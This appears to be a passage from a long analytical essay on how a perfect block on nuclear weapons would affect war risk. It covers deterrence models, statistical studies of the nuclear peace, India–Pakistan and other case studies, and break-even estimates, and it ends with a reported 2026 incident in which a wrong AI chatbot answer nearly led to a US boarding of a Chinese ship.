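*nq*(1 − *q*) / [*nq*(1 − *q*) + *α*]

*n* measures how prone the two countries are to nuclear accidents and miscalculation during a war, and *α* measures how quickly wars end by conventional means. With *n* = 0.2 and *α* = 1, an evenly matched war has about a 4.8 percent chance of turning nuclear. If the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning, the nuclear risk falls to 1.8 percent, because the war will probably be short.

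This differs from Powell's model, in which more force always means more risk. Schram uses the difference to explain why the Soviet Union sent such a large force against the Hungarian Revolution in 1956. An overwhelming force could end the uprising before the crisis grew into a war with the West.

To deter a challenge, the defender's army has to meet two conditions. It must be strong enough to make war unattractive to the challenger, which requires

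*q* ≥ *αV*₁ / (*c*₁ + *nN*₁)

It must also be strong enough for the defender itself to be willing to fight, which requires

*q* ≥ 1 − *αV*₂ / (*c*₂ + *nN*₂)

In both conditions, *V* is the value of the territory, *c* is the cost of conventional fighting per unit of time, and *N* is the damage from a nuclear exchange. The subscript 1 refers to the challenger and 2 to the defender. A perfect block sets *n* to zero.

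Suppose that *α* is 1, each side loses 125 per unit of time in conventional fighting, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear exchange. In an evenly matched conventional war, each side would then lose about 31, close to the 30 in the Lahore example. The table shows the results for a major city and a minor outpost.

| Territory | Value to challenger | Value to defender | Chance of winning needed to deter, *n* = 0.2 | Chance of winning needed to deter, perfect block |
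|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major city | 100 | 250 | 31% | 80% |
| Minor outpost | 20 | 20 | 94% | 84% |

Nuclear risk lets the city's defender deter an attack with an army that would probably lose, because the challenger fears the war could turn nuclear. Without that risk, the defender needs an army that would probably win.

The outpost is different because neither side values it much, and the defender may not be willing to risk nuclear war for it. The challenger knows this and can take the outpost without a fight. A perfect block makes the defender more willing to resist, so a somewhat smaller army is enough to deter the challenge.

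Schram finds that war occurs under a wider range of conditions when the nuclear risk is lower, and the range is widest when the risk is zero. But nuclear risk can prevent a war either by deterring the challenger or by leading the defender to give way. So in some of the additional wars under a block, a country would be resisting an attack that it would previously have let succeed.

In the model, only the defender can build up its army, and Schram notes that some results may not hold if the challenger can too. Neither state can choose to use nuclear weapons, so the model doesn't cover a Pakistan that would launch them deliberately to avoid being conquered. If Pakistan would do so, the block would remove more deterrence than the table suggests.

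The model also assumes that the defender knows the size of the nuclear risk when it builds its army. If a block came into force overnight, a country that had been relying on a 31 percent chance of winning would suddenly need an 80 percent chance, and recruiting and equipping the extra troops would take years. Most nuclear-armed states would already have armies to build on, though. NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent heavily on conventional forces throughout the Cold War even though both had nuclear weapons.

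### Why the two sides might still settle

War would still take lives and money. If India and Pakistan both know roughly how a war would end, they should be able to agree on something close to that result without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon made this argument in 1995, and it is a serious objection to the idea that blocking nuclear weapons would lead straight to war.

Suppose the two countries are arguing over how to divide something worth 100. As before, India has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it and would lose 30 in the conventional fighting, so war is worth 30 to India. Pakistan has a 40 percent chance and would lose the same amount, so war is worth 10 to Pakistan. Both would do better with any deal that gives India between 30 and 90 and leaves Pakistan the rest.

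A 5 percent risk of a nuclear war in which each side would lose 1,000 lowers the expected value of war by another 50 for each. War is now worth −20 to India and −40 to Pakistan, so both prefer every possible division to war, including the existing one, in which Pakistan keeps everything.

A perfect block therefore narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Before the block, India's share could be anything from 0 to 100. Afterwards it has to be between 30 and 90, and the existing division is outside that range. The first result of a block could be successful blackmail, because India might win a concession by threatening a conventional attack, without having to fight.

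A deal may still fail if both sides are too confident. Van Evera argues in *Causes of War* that war becomes more likely when governments exaggerate their chances of winning or underestimate the cost. Suppose India thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, while Pakistan puts its own chance at 80 percent. India now expects 60 from a war and Pakistan expects 50. Together they expect 110, but there is only 100 to divide, so no deal can satisfy both.

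With the nuclear risk included, the same two governments would expect 10 and 0 from war, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. Even if each side were certain of victory, war would be worth only 20 to each. The nuclear danger makes a deal possible even when both governments badly misjudge the conventional war.

Such misjudgments are quite possible. Jervis notes that conventional wars don't have to be long and ruinous, citing Germany's victories in 1939–40 and Israel's in 1967. Over many years, either side may come to believe it has found a way to win quickly. If both were certain a war would last for years, the chance of war would be slight.

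A deal may also fail because neither side can trust the other to keep it. Suppose Pakistan offers India a strip of hills near Lahore. The hills might satisfy India today, but they would also make Lahore easier to attack next year, and India couldn't prove that it would never attack. Pakistan might prefer to fight while it still holds the hills.

India would have a similar worry if Pakistan began building a larger army. In five years Pakistan might be strong enough to take back whatever it had given up, so India might attack while it still had the advantage.

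Van Evera finds that sharp changes in relative power lead to war by tempting a declining state to attack early, rushing diplomacy, and making agreements less valuable. Nine major wars since 1756 arguably grew out of such changes, or out of false beliefs that they were happening. Van Evera thinks real changes of this kind are rare and governments more often imagine them. A perfect block on nuclear weapons would cause a real change in relative power, and every government would know about it.

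None of this makes war certain. Brazil could probably overrun Uruguay, which has no nuclear weapons, but nobody expects it to try. India and Pakistan have a territorial dispute, a history of war and little trust in each other, so a block would be much more dangerous for them than for two countries content with their border.

### A world of perfect defences

Reagan's plan for missile defence in the 1980s raised the similar question of what would happen if both superpowers could stop every nuclear attack. Charles Glaser examined this question in 1984, and his book *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy* (1990) compared mutual vulnerability with perfect defences on both sides, American superiority and nuclear disarmament.

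If both superpowers had perfect defences, neither could threaten the other's cities, so starting a conventional war would be less dangerous. In the attacker's calculation, *r* would fall to zero, or very close to it, as it would with a perfect block.

Perfect defences would also be fragile. If the Soviet Union could already land 1,000 warheads on the United States, landing another 100 would make little difference. But if both countries had perfect defences and the Soviet Union then found a way to get 100 warheads through, it could destroy American cities without fear of retaliation. Each side would have a strong reason to look for such a method and to fear that the other had already found one.

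An AI that blocked nuclear weapons might avoid this problem if it controlled both countries' weapons and neither could tamper with it, but not if one country could find a way around it.

A perfect block would also remove more deterrence than perfect homeland defences would. Suppose India could protect its cities from every missile, but not its armoured divisions inside Pakistan. Pakistan could still threaten those divisions with short-range nuclear weapons. A perfect block would remove that threat too.

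Van Evera concludes that defences able to protect whole populations would create far greater dangers than they removed, and that the major powers have to learn to live with mutual vulnerability. The main reason is that nuclear weapons make conquest very difficult, and Van Evera considers easy conquest one of the most important causes of war. But this peaceful effect depends on who has the weapons. Van Evera thinks they make a world of "neurotic rogue states" even more violent. Someone who expected such states to control more of the world's arsenals would have a better reason to want nuclear weapons blocked.

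### Who would have more freedom to act, and who less

States with stronger conventional forces than their nuclear-armed opponents would gain the most freedom to act. India could put more pressure on Pakistan, the United States and South Korea on North Korea, and NATO on Russia. As Arms Control Wonk pointed out, Russia now has the problem NATO had in the early Cold War, when NATO relied on nuclear weapons to make up for its weaker conventional forces.

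Weaker states would also have less freedom to attack. If Pakistan sent fighters into Kashmir, for instance, it could no longer count on the danger of nuclear war to limit India's response. India, which has answered earlier attacks with air strikes, might then send an army.

China would be less exposed than Pakistan. Arms Control Wonk argued in 2017 that China faced no real threat of a land invasion. A war over Taiwan would be less dangerous both for China to start and for the United States to join. Whether Taiwan became safer would depend on the balance of conventional forces and on how willing the United States was to fight.

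Geography would matter more too. Van Evera lists oceans, mountains and long distances among the obstacles to conquest. The United States has an ocean on either side. Israel is small and many of its people live near its borders, so it has much less room to recover from a successful invasion.

American allies could become either safer or less safe. The American guarantee would lose its nuclear part, but the conventional part could become easier to believe, because defending Paris would no longer risk a nuclear strike on New York. A president might be more willing to send troops to defend Estonia if the war could not turn nuclear. But those troops would have to cross an ocean, while the Russian army would only have to cross the border.

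## Have nuclear weapons kept the great powers from fighting?

Blocking nuclear weapons would make war more likely only if the fear of nuclear war has been preventing some wars. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years and never fought each other openly. Many people credit their nuclear arsenals for this, though governments also have other reasons to avoid war. Researchers can't test how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons, so they have compared large numbers of countries, asked how unusual the peace since 1945 is, and studied the few occasions when nuclear-armed states did fight.

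### A factor of 2.7 million

Most statistical studies use the dyad-year, one pair of states in one year, as their unit. India and Pakistan in 1995 are one dyad-year, and so are Botswana and Costa Rica. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, analyzed more than 450,000 dyad-years. He found that the odds of war were much lower when both states had nuclear weapons, but that wars and smaller military disputes were both more likely when only one did. He also found more risk-taking in minor disputes between nuclear-armed states, and interpreted the results as support for the stability-instability paradox.

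The size of the effect was hard to believe. According to *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015), it implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. The raw counts in *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) help explain where such a number could come from.

| Pair of states | Dyad-years with war | Dyad-years without war | Share with war |
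|---|---|---|---|
| Both have nuclear weapons | 0 | 805 | 0% |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 | 0.014% |

The usual model for data like these is logistic regression. In simplified form it is

log [*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *a* + *bN*

*P* is the chance that a pair goes to war in a given year, and *N* is 1 if both states have nuclear weapons and 0 otherwise. (A full model adds other influences on war, such as distance.) The program looks for the values of *a* and *b* that make the historical record most probable. No nuclear pair in the record went to war, so a lower *b* always fits slightly better. A *b* of −10 fits better than −5, and −20 fits better still. Statisticians call this problem separation, and even one war between a nuclear pair would have given *b* a best value. Without one, the program stops when the improvement becomes too small to register, and prints the number it has reached.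 A factor of 2.7 million corresponds to a *b* of about −14.8.

The peaceful record is much weaker evidence than the estimate suggests. If nuclear weapons made no difference, and pairs of nuclear-armed states fought at the same rate as other pairs, we would expect about 0.11 wars in their 805 dyad-years. The chance of seeing no war would be about 90 percent. If nuclear weapons made war a hundred times less likely, that chance would be 99.9 percent. Because peace is likely in both cases, the data can barely distinguish between them.

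Bell and Miller looked at the question again with methods they considered more appropriate. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less belligerent at low levels of conflict.

They handled separation with a correction devised by the statistician David Firth, which has a problem of its own. In the simplest case it amounts to adding half a dyad-year to each of the four counts in the table. Nuclear pairs then have half a war in 806 dyad-years, or 0.062 percent, while the other pairs stay at 0.014 percent. Two states with nuclear weapons now look about 4.5 times as likely to fight as other pairs, although the data contain no war between them. (Beiser-McGrath, working from rounded figures, says six times.)

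Beiser-McGrath shows the same thing happening with economic sanctions. In about 370,000 dyad-years from 1951 to 1999, no pair of states went to war in the year that sanctions began. The correction still produced a statistically significant finding that sanctions make war more likely. A milder correction gave an estimate in the same direction as the data, but it mostly reflected the correction's built-in assumption because the data contained so little information. *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (Rainey 2016) also finds that Firth's method often gives narrower ranges of uncertainty than even a highly sceptical starting assumption would.

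The zero in the table is debatable because it leaves out the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts more than 1,000 deaths in that conflict, enough to meet the usual definition of a war. If it is included, the war rate for nuclear pairs is about nine times the rate for the other pairs.

Bell and Miller were right to reject the 2.7 million figure. But their failure to find a significant difference is not good evidence that none exists, because a study with so few pairs of nuclear-armed states could easily miss a large difference.

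### Finding a fair comparison

Botswana and Costa Rica have no reason to fight, so their peaceful record is little evidence of what India and Pakistan would have done without nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, make this objection to earlier studies. They score conflict between each pair of states by the hostility of their disputes and the number of battle deaths. From 1954 to 2010, the average score was 0.25 for nuclear pairs and 0.01 for pairs without nuclear weapons.

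This could mean that nuclear weapons cause conflict, but it is more likely that states with dangerous enemies tend to build them. The strength of the evidence for deterrence therefore depends heavily on how often nuclear pairs would have fought without their weapons, which nobody knows. If they would have fought at 25 times the ordinary rate, for example, we would expect 2.7 wars in Rauchhaus's 805 dyad-years, and the chance of none would be only 6 percent. The absence of war would then look like real evidence for deterrence. Counting Kargil as a war would weaken that evidence, because the chance of one war or none would be 24 percent.

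The same difficulty affects studies of whether nuclear weapons make a state more aggressive. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, when one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. They thought this was because nuclear-armed states expand their interests, not because the weapons let them attack stronger neighbours safely. Suh (2023) reanalysed the evidence in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* and found that the result relied heavily on pooling every pair of states in the world in one regression. With methods that allow for differences between pairs, the emboldening effect was not robust, but there was a robust deterrent effect, with other states less likely to target a nuclear-armed state in a military dispute.

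Suh's finding is some of the best statistical evidence that making nuclear weapons unusable would remove real protection. But the disputes it covers can be as minor as a threat, so it doesn't show how many invasions nuclear weapons have prevented.

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to build a better comparison for individual rivalries, using a method called synthetic control. It combines several pairs of states that did not both have nuclear weapons, weighting them so that their conflict record and other characteristics match those of the rivals as closely as possible in the period before both rivals had the bomb. Any later gap between the two conflict records is the estimated effect of nuclear weapons.

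| Real pair | Both nuclear-armed from | Largest parts of the blend | Conflict afterwards, compared with the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel 57%, Greece–Turkey 32% | Clearly higher |
| China–India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 53%, Greece–Turkey 35% | About the same |
| North Korea–United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 35%, Greece–Turkey 29% | Lower |

Only India and Pakistan fit the paradox. Bailo and Goldsmith also tested a narrower version, based on Powell's model of brinkmanship, which predicts more conflict when the weaker state cares more about the dispute. Pakistan meets that condition over Kashmir, and North Korea meets it over the survival of its government, but conflict increased only for Pakistan. The North Korean result rests on only four years of data. Bailo and Goldsmith conclude that the paradox has little systematic support.

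Even the Indian and Pakistani result is shaky. More than half of the blend they are compared with is Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979, so it is not surprising that India and Pakistan look violent beside them after 1990. An insurgency in Kashmir had also begun in the late 1980s, before the date Bailo and Goldsmith use for Pakistan's bomb, so some of the increase may have had little to do with the bomb.

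The scale also treats every war with at least 1,000 deaths alike and averages conflict over five years. The years around Kargil therefore score higher than those around the 1965 and 1971 wars, which were deadlier but followed quieter periods. The result reflects how often India and Pakistan fought, and nuclear weapons may still have made their largest wars smaller.

### Disputes and proxy wars

Kroenig and Trager avoided the Botswana problem by comparing nuclear-armed states only with one another. Their data covered 624 dyad-years (a dyad-year is one pair of states in one year) from 1950 to 1992. They counted the balance between two states as stable if each could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, occurred in 10 percent of the stable dyad-years and 4 percent of the unstable ones.

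After accounting for distance, trade and other influences, a move from an unstable balance to a stable one was associated with a 952 percent increase in the chance of a dispute, from 0.05 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The estimate is very imprecise. The 95 percent range runs from almost zero to 0.4 percent for the first figure and from almost zero to 3.4 percent for the second.

Rivals that expect trouble may also work harder to secure their weapons, so the danger of conflict could be causing the stability. Kroenig and Trager tried to adjust for this, and the increase fell to about 400 percent. The pattern remained when they left out the US-Soviet and India-Pakistan rivalries, so these best-known cases don't account for all of it.

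The whole sample included only 46 disputes. If the pattern is causal, a perfect block might bring more threats and clashes. We can learn little from these data about whether more of them would grow into invasions.

Nuclear-armed states can also fight through others, as the United States did when it armed the Afghan guerrillas fighting Soviet troops in the 1980s. The standard datasets mostly miss such conflicts. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. They think earlier studies disagreed so much because those studies left out indirect conflict.

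Nuclear weapons may have turned some direct wars into proxy wars, in which case making the weapons unusable might turn some proxy wars back into direct ones. But many nuclear-armed states are also great powers, with clients and the money to support them. The United States and the Soviet Union would probably have competed in Africa and Asia even if neither had built a bomb.

All these studies have very little data. Bailo and Goldsmith's data contain 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states, of which 25 had no militarized conflict at all and most of the rest had little. Adding years helps less than it seems to, because another peaceful year between Britain and France adds almost no information. The same shortage affects a study which found that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win crises. In *Survivability, Not Superiority*, Higgins and colleagues calculated the uncertainty correctly using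 the same data, and the result was no longer statistically significant. They say that nuclear crises are so rare that drawing conclusions from the available data is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

### How surprising is the long peace?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis popularized the phrase "the long peace" for the absence of war between the superpowers after 1945. He attributed it in large part to nuclear weapons, but also to other factors, such as spy satellites and a simple balance between two dominant states. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz considered nuclear weapons even more important. He argued that leaders in 1914 could hope for a quick victory with bearable losses, but a leader facing a nuclear-armed enemy doesn't need good judgment to see that losing several cities would outweigh any gain.

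John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the peace between the great powers after 1945. In his view, both superpowers already knew from the Second World War what another great-power war would be like, and both were fairly content with what they had won. He compared conventional war to jumping from a fifth-floor window and nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor one, which is worse, though hardly anyone wants to do either.

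The comparison works only if a conventional war looks as bad as a fall from the fifth floor. Jervis has a good reply, which is that conventional wars can be quick, with few losses. A government that expects to win in six weeks may see little danger in going to war.

The long peace may not need a special explanation. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, cite Jack Levy's estimate that, judging by the previous five centuries, the probability of 44 years without a war among the leading powers was about 0.005. They argue that this estimate makes the peace look more remarkable than it was. The United States and Russia had never fought a war before 1945 either, even though at various times they had territorial disputes and traded little.

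Siverson and Ward date the long peace from 1947 to 1989, a span of 42 years. They counted every 42-year stretch of peace between two major powers from 1816 to 2000, including overlapping ones. Such stretches made up about a third of the pairs' peaceful years, so 42 years of peace between two given powers is not unusual. But many of these stretches fall partly or wholly after 1945. If nuclear weapons caused the peace after 1945, counting it as part of the normal pattern hides their effect.

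Their comparison with an earlier period is more persuasive. There were an average of 19.9 pairs of major powers per year from 1871 to 1913, against 11.8 from 1947 to 2000. The earlier period therefore had many more opportunities for war and no nuclear weapons, yet its only war between major powers was the Russo-Japanese War. But that period ended with the outbreak of the First World War in 1914, so it is not an encouraging precedent for relying on peace without nuclear deterrence.

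In the later period, China sent its army to fight the United States, Britain and France in the Korean War, even though the United States had nuclear weapons and China had none. This counts against the view that having nuclear weapons is enough to keep a great power from being attacked, although American forces were fighting in Korea and not defending their own country.

By a rough measure, wars between major powers have probably become less likely since the Korean War, though the strength of the evidence depends partly on which wars one counts. Siverson and Ward list nine wars between 1816 and 1945 with major powers on both sides, or about one every 14 years. If such wars had kept starting at random at that rate, the chance of none between 1953 and 2026 would be less than 1 percent. Counting the three that began in 1938 and 1939 as one raises that chance to about 2 percent.

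The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a more cautious conclusion in 2018 by modelling the timing and size of interstate wars in general, from 1823 to 2003. A few wars are so much larger than the rest that long quiet periods and terrible ones can both occur without any change in the underlying risk. Clauset found that the peace since 1945 was not unusual under this model, and would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he says the idea that the peace will last is not on very firm statistical ground.

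Clauset's finding doesn't contradict the rough calculation above, because most interstate wars don't have great powers on both sides. It is also consistent with a real change that the data are too sparse to confirm.

Even if the peace among the great powers were clearly surprising, nuclear weapons might not be the cause. Germany and Japan, which had fought in most of the great-power wars since 1900, became American allies after 1945. The United States kept troops in Europe and Asia, and the European empires broke up. Any of these changes could have made great-power war less likely.

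### Four conflicts between or beside nuclear-armed states

Unlike counts of wars, individual crises give some evidence of what governments feared. On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. China had tested its first nuclear weapon less than five years earlier, and its arsenal was tiny compared with the Soviet one. More fighting followed that month and again in August. Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear facilities, and by October the two governments were negotiating.

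Bailo and Goldsmith note that conflict between China and the Soviet Union was low from 1949 to 1964, when only the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and rose substantially once China had them too. The rise seems to fit the paradox, but politics could explain the timing just as well, because the two countries began that period as allies and quarrelled bitterly around 1960. Conflict also subsided after about two decades, though both still had nuclear weapons.

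The 1969 clashes show that two nuclear-armed states can fight each other directly, and that the weaker one may start the fighting. They also suggest that nuclear threats can do more than prevent an attack, since fear of a Soviet nuclear strike may have helped push China to negotiate. If so, a block on nuclear weapons would have removed that pressure, and Moscow would have had to accept the border as it was or consider a much larger conventional war.

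India and Pakistan fought the Kargil War in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain positions on the Indian side. India fought to recover them, but its cabinet forbade its forces to cross the line, although Indian troops had entered Pakistani territory in the wars of 1965 and 1971. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint*, India did not widen the war even when the first weeks went badly and the army had prepared a large counteroffensive elsewhere.

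Scholars disagree about why India showed restraint at Kargil. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, considers nuclear deterrence the best explanation, but according to the Bulletin's article, Kargil was not a case of nuclear deterrence. V.P. Malik, who commanded the Indian army at the time, has said that political leaders wanted international support and thought restraint would win it. Sumit Ganguly replies that an angry public, an approaching election and a government with few qualms about force would have overridden such worries, so the main reason must have been Pakistan's arsenal. Ganguly infers this from what Indian leaders did, without a clear statement from them, and Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the matter.

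Pakistan's motives are just as uncertain. The War on the Rocks article *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang's view that the new weapons made Pakistan bolder for a while.

Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argues that South Asia does not fit the stability-instability paradox. If nuclear war seemed unlikely, India could answer a Pakistani attack with its stronger army, and Pakistan would be afraid to start one. In Kapur's view, Pakistan can attack because nuclear war seems possible. The danger deters a full Indian response and draws foreign attention to Kashmir, which Pakistan wants. Kapur's account of Kargil fits this argument less well, since in 2008 Kapur cited Malik's explanation that India held back mainly because of world opinion.

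If Kapur's general argument is right, a block would leave India freer to answer a limited attack with an invasion. But if Malik is right about Kargil, India might have stayed on its side of the Line of Control even if nuclear weapons had been unusable.

*Just Like Yesterday* (2023) recounts that President Putin began Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 with a nuclear warning, threatening anyone who interfered with consequences "you have never seen in history". NATO countries sent Ukraine weapons but no armies. The motive for restraint is easier to document here than at Kargil, because President Biden said in March 2022 that direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III. Still, Ukraine was not a NATO member, and the United States might have avoided fighting Russia's large conventional army even without the nuclear danger.

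Russia's nuclear arsenal did not stop Ukrainian forces from entering its Kursk region in August 2024 and holding part of it for months, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response. An invader can evidently take some land from a nuclear-armed state without provoking a nuclear response if the invasion doesn't threaten the state's survival. This fits better with the idea that nuclear weapons limit the size of wars than with the idea that they prevent every attack.

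The stability-instability paradox has been less helpful in explaining the war. In *Ignore the Paradox*, published by E-International Relations, Bailo and Goldsmith point out that Andrew Kydd used it to argue that the war would probably stay contained, while Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson used it to warn of a wider conventional war. Bailo and Goldsmith think ordinary nuclear deterrence explains NATO's caution well enough, and they see no good evidence that the nuclear balance emboldened Russia to invade.

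In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought after insurgent attacks that India blamed on Pakistan. *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* (Park 2026) describes Indian precision strikes with drones and long-range weapons, and a measured response by Pakistan. Park argues that each side used force because it was certain the other's fear of nuclear war would prevent a full invasion.

Park also says that both governments accepted outside mediation quickly because of a shared "nuclear anxiety". That anxiety is hard to reconcile with being certain that the conflict would stay limited. Perhaps they grew less certain as the fighting went on, but that would mean the risk of escalation was higher than they had thought at first. Park's argument is also difficult to test because it treats both the attacks and the restraint as effects of nuclear weapons.

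During the 1999 Kargil war, India would not let its aircraft cross the Line of Control. In 2025 it struck air and missile bases inside Pakistan, even though Pakistan's nuclear arsenal had grown a great deal. Either the nuclear danger was not what held India back in 1999, or Indian leaders have since come to believe that they can go much further without setting off a nuclear war. If the second is true, blocking nuclear weapons would remove less restraint today than it would have in 1999, at least on air strikes. Neither conflict shows what would stop India from trying to take a major city such as Lahore.

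### From working weapons to blocked ones

All this evidence comes from a world in which nuclear weapons work. None of the datasets contains a case like a block, in which nine states that have relied on nuclear weapons for years or decades would lose the use of them on the same day.

Countries that never had nuclear weapons have built their armies and chosen their allies to manage without them. Argentina and Brazil are at peace without the bomb, but neither ever planned to use one to stop the other's tanks, as Pakistan plans to do against India. So even a perfect study showing that pairs of nuclear-armed countries are no more peaceful than similar pairs without the weapons would not show that Pakistan could lose its arsenal safely. Such a study would be a better guide to how India and Pakistan might get along after many years of adjustment than to the first few months after the loss.

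The closest real examples are states that gave up their nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990, and nobody invaded. But it chose when to disarm, did so as the wars on its borders were ending, and had no nuclear-armed rival next door. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. But Ukraine had never fully controlled those warheads, and the twenty-year gap makes it hard to say that giving them up led to the seizure. In both cases only one side gave up its weapons, whereas a universal block would disable every country's.

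The block would also leave in place most of the other possible causes of the long peace. If Mueller was right, the memory of the world wars and satisfaction with what they have would still restrain the great powers, but if Waltz was right, they would have lost their main reason for caution. It is hard to tell from the record since 1945 which explanation is correct, because governments learned in that same year how destructive a second world war was and what an atomic bomb does.

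## Weighing more conventional war against less nuclear war

We can't tell from history how many extra wars a block on nuclear weapons would cause, but we can ask how many it would have to cause before it did more harm than good. A block looks reckless if one extra war a century would cancel the benefit, but it could still save lives overall, despite terrible side effects, if canceling the benefit would take an extra war every few years.

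### A break-even sum

Suppose that, without a block, nuclear war has a 0.3 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 1 billion people. Conventional great-power war has a 0.2 percent chance and would kill 50 million. (All four figures are illustrative.) The expected number of deaths, meaning the average over a very long run of years, is

0.003 × 1,000 million + 0.002 × 50 million = 3.1 million a year

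Nuclear war accounts for 3.0 million of the 3.1 million expected deaths. A perfect block would remove that part, so the chance of conventional war could rise to 6.2 percent a year, or about one war on the scale of a world war every 16 years, before expected deaths returned to 3.1 million.

Suppose the block fails in one conventional war in ten, and that war turns nuclear. A conventional war would then kill 150 million people on average, which is 50 million plus a tenth of the 1 billion killed in a nuclear war. The break-even rate falls to about 2.1 percent a year, or one war every 48 years.

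In general, the break-even rate is

(*wW* + *nN*) / (*W* + *fN*)

Here *w* is the yearly chance of conventional war without a block, *W* is its death toll, *n* and *N* are the same quantities for nuclear war, and *f* is the share of conventional wars that break the block. Today's risk of conventional war hardly affects the result. If *w* were zero, the break-even rate for a perfect block would still be 6 percent.

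### How likely nuclear war is

There has been one nuclear war, in 1945. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) calculate that one war in 72 years implies a rate of about 1.4 percent a year, but they don't trust that figure. In 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons, so it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. On the other hand, several later incidents might have ended in nuclear war, and a severe enough war would have left nobody to count it. They list 60 such incidents and 14 routes to nuclear war, several of which begin with a conventional war. They don't give a probability because historians disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war.

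Other researchers have been willing to guess. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman borrows an engineering method of examining how often the early steps towards an accident have happened. For example, no Concorde passenger had been killed before the crash of 2000, but the plane's tyres had failed far more often than those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank.

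An earlier version of Hellman's model, which Baum and colleagues describe, estimates the yearly chance of full-scale war through a repeat of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Hellman counted three events in about 50 years that might have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year. One of the three did, so he put the chance of an event becoming a crisis at 0.33. Nobody knows how often such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, or how often one use would lead to full-scale war, so he tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 for each. Multiplying the four numbers gives between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. His estimate for all routes to full-scale war combined is on the order of 1 percent a year.

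*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models only one route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Its median estimate of the probability is 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. It assumes that false alarms are as common now as they were around 1980.

The long nuclear peace doesn't rule out the higher figures. Steward argues in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* that the record is still consistent with one nuclear war a century. At that rate, or 1 percent a year, the chance of no nuclear war between 1955 and 2026 would be about even.

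Forecasters mostly give lower numbers. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent, or about 0.25 percent a year, and the median superforecaster said 1 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year. It isn't clear how much the experts' knowledge helps them forecast. In a 1997 survey that the paper cites, nuclear experts gave a 29 percent chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 50 years, and laypeople gave 30 percent.

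The illustrative 0.3 percent is close to the experts' figure, but those experts were estimating the risk of 10 million deaths, and the calculation assumes 1 billion. A 2022 forecasting tournament used a closer threshold, nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. Experts in the tournament put the risk at about 0.12 percent a year, and superforecasters put it at about 0.06 percent. Using the tournament experts' figure lowers the break-even rate for a perfect block from 6.2 to 2.6 percent.

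### A mistake about a Chinese ship

A recent incident shows how an early step towards war can happen by accident. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a false intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

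Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays an account from CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo and got a wrong answer. The analyst then used AI again to put the answer into a standard report format, which made it look like ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials checked the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

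CNN relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and the network could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Schuler's account mentions no nuclear alert. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to answer the boarding with force, the fighting to spread, and one side to use nuclear weapons on a huge scale.

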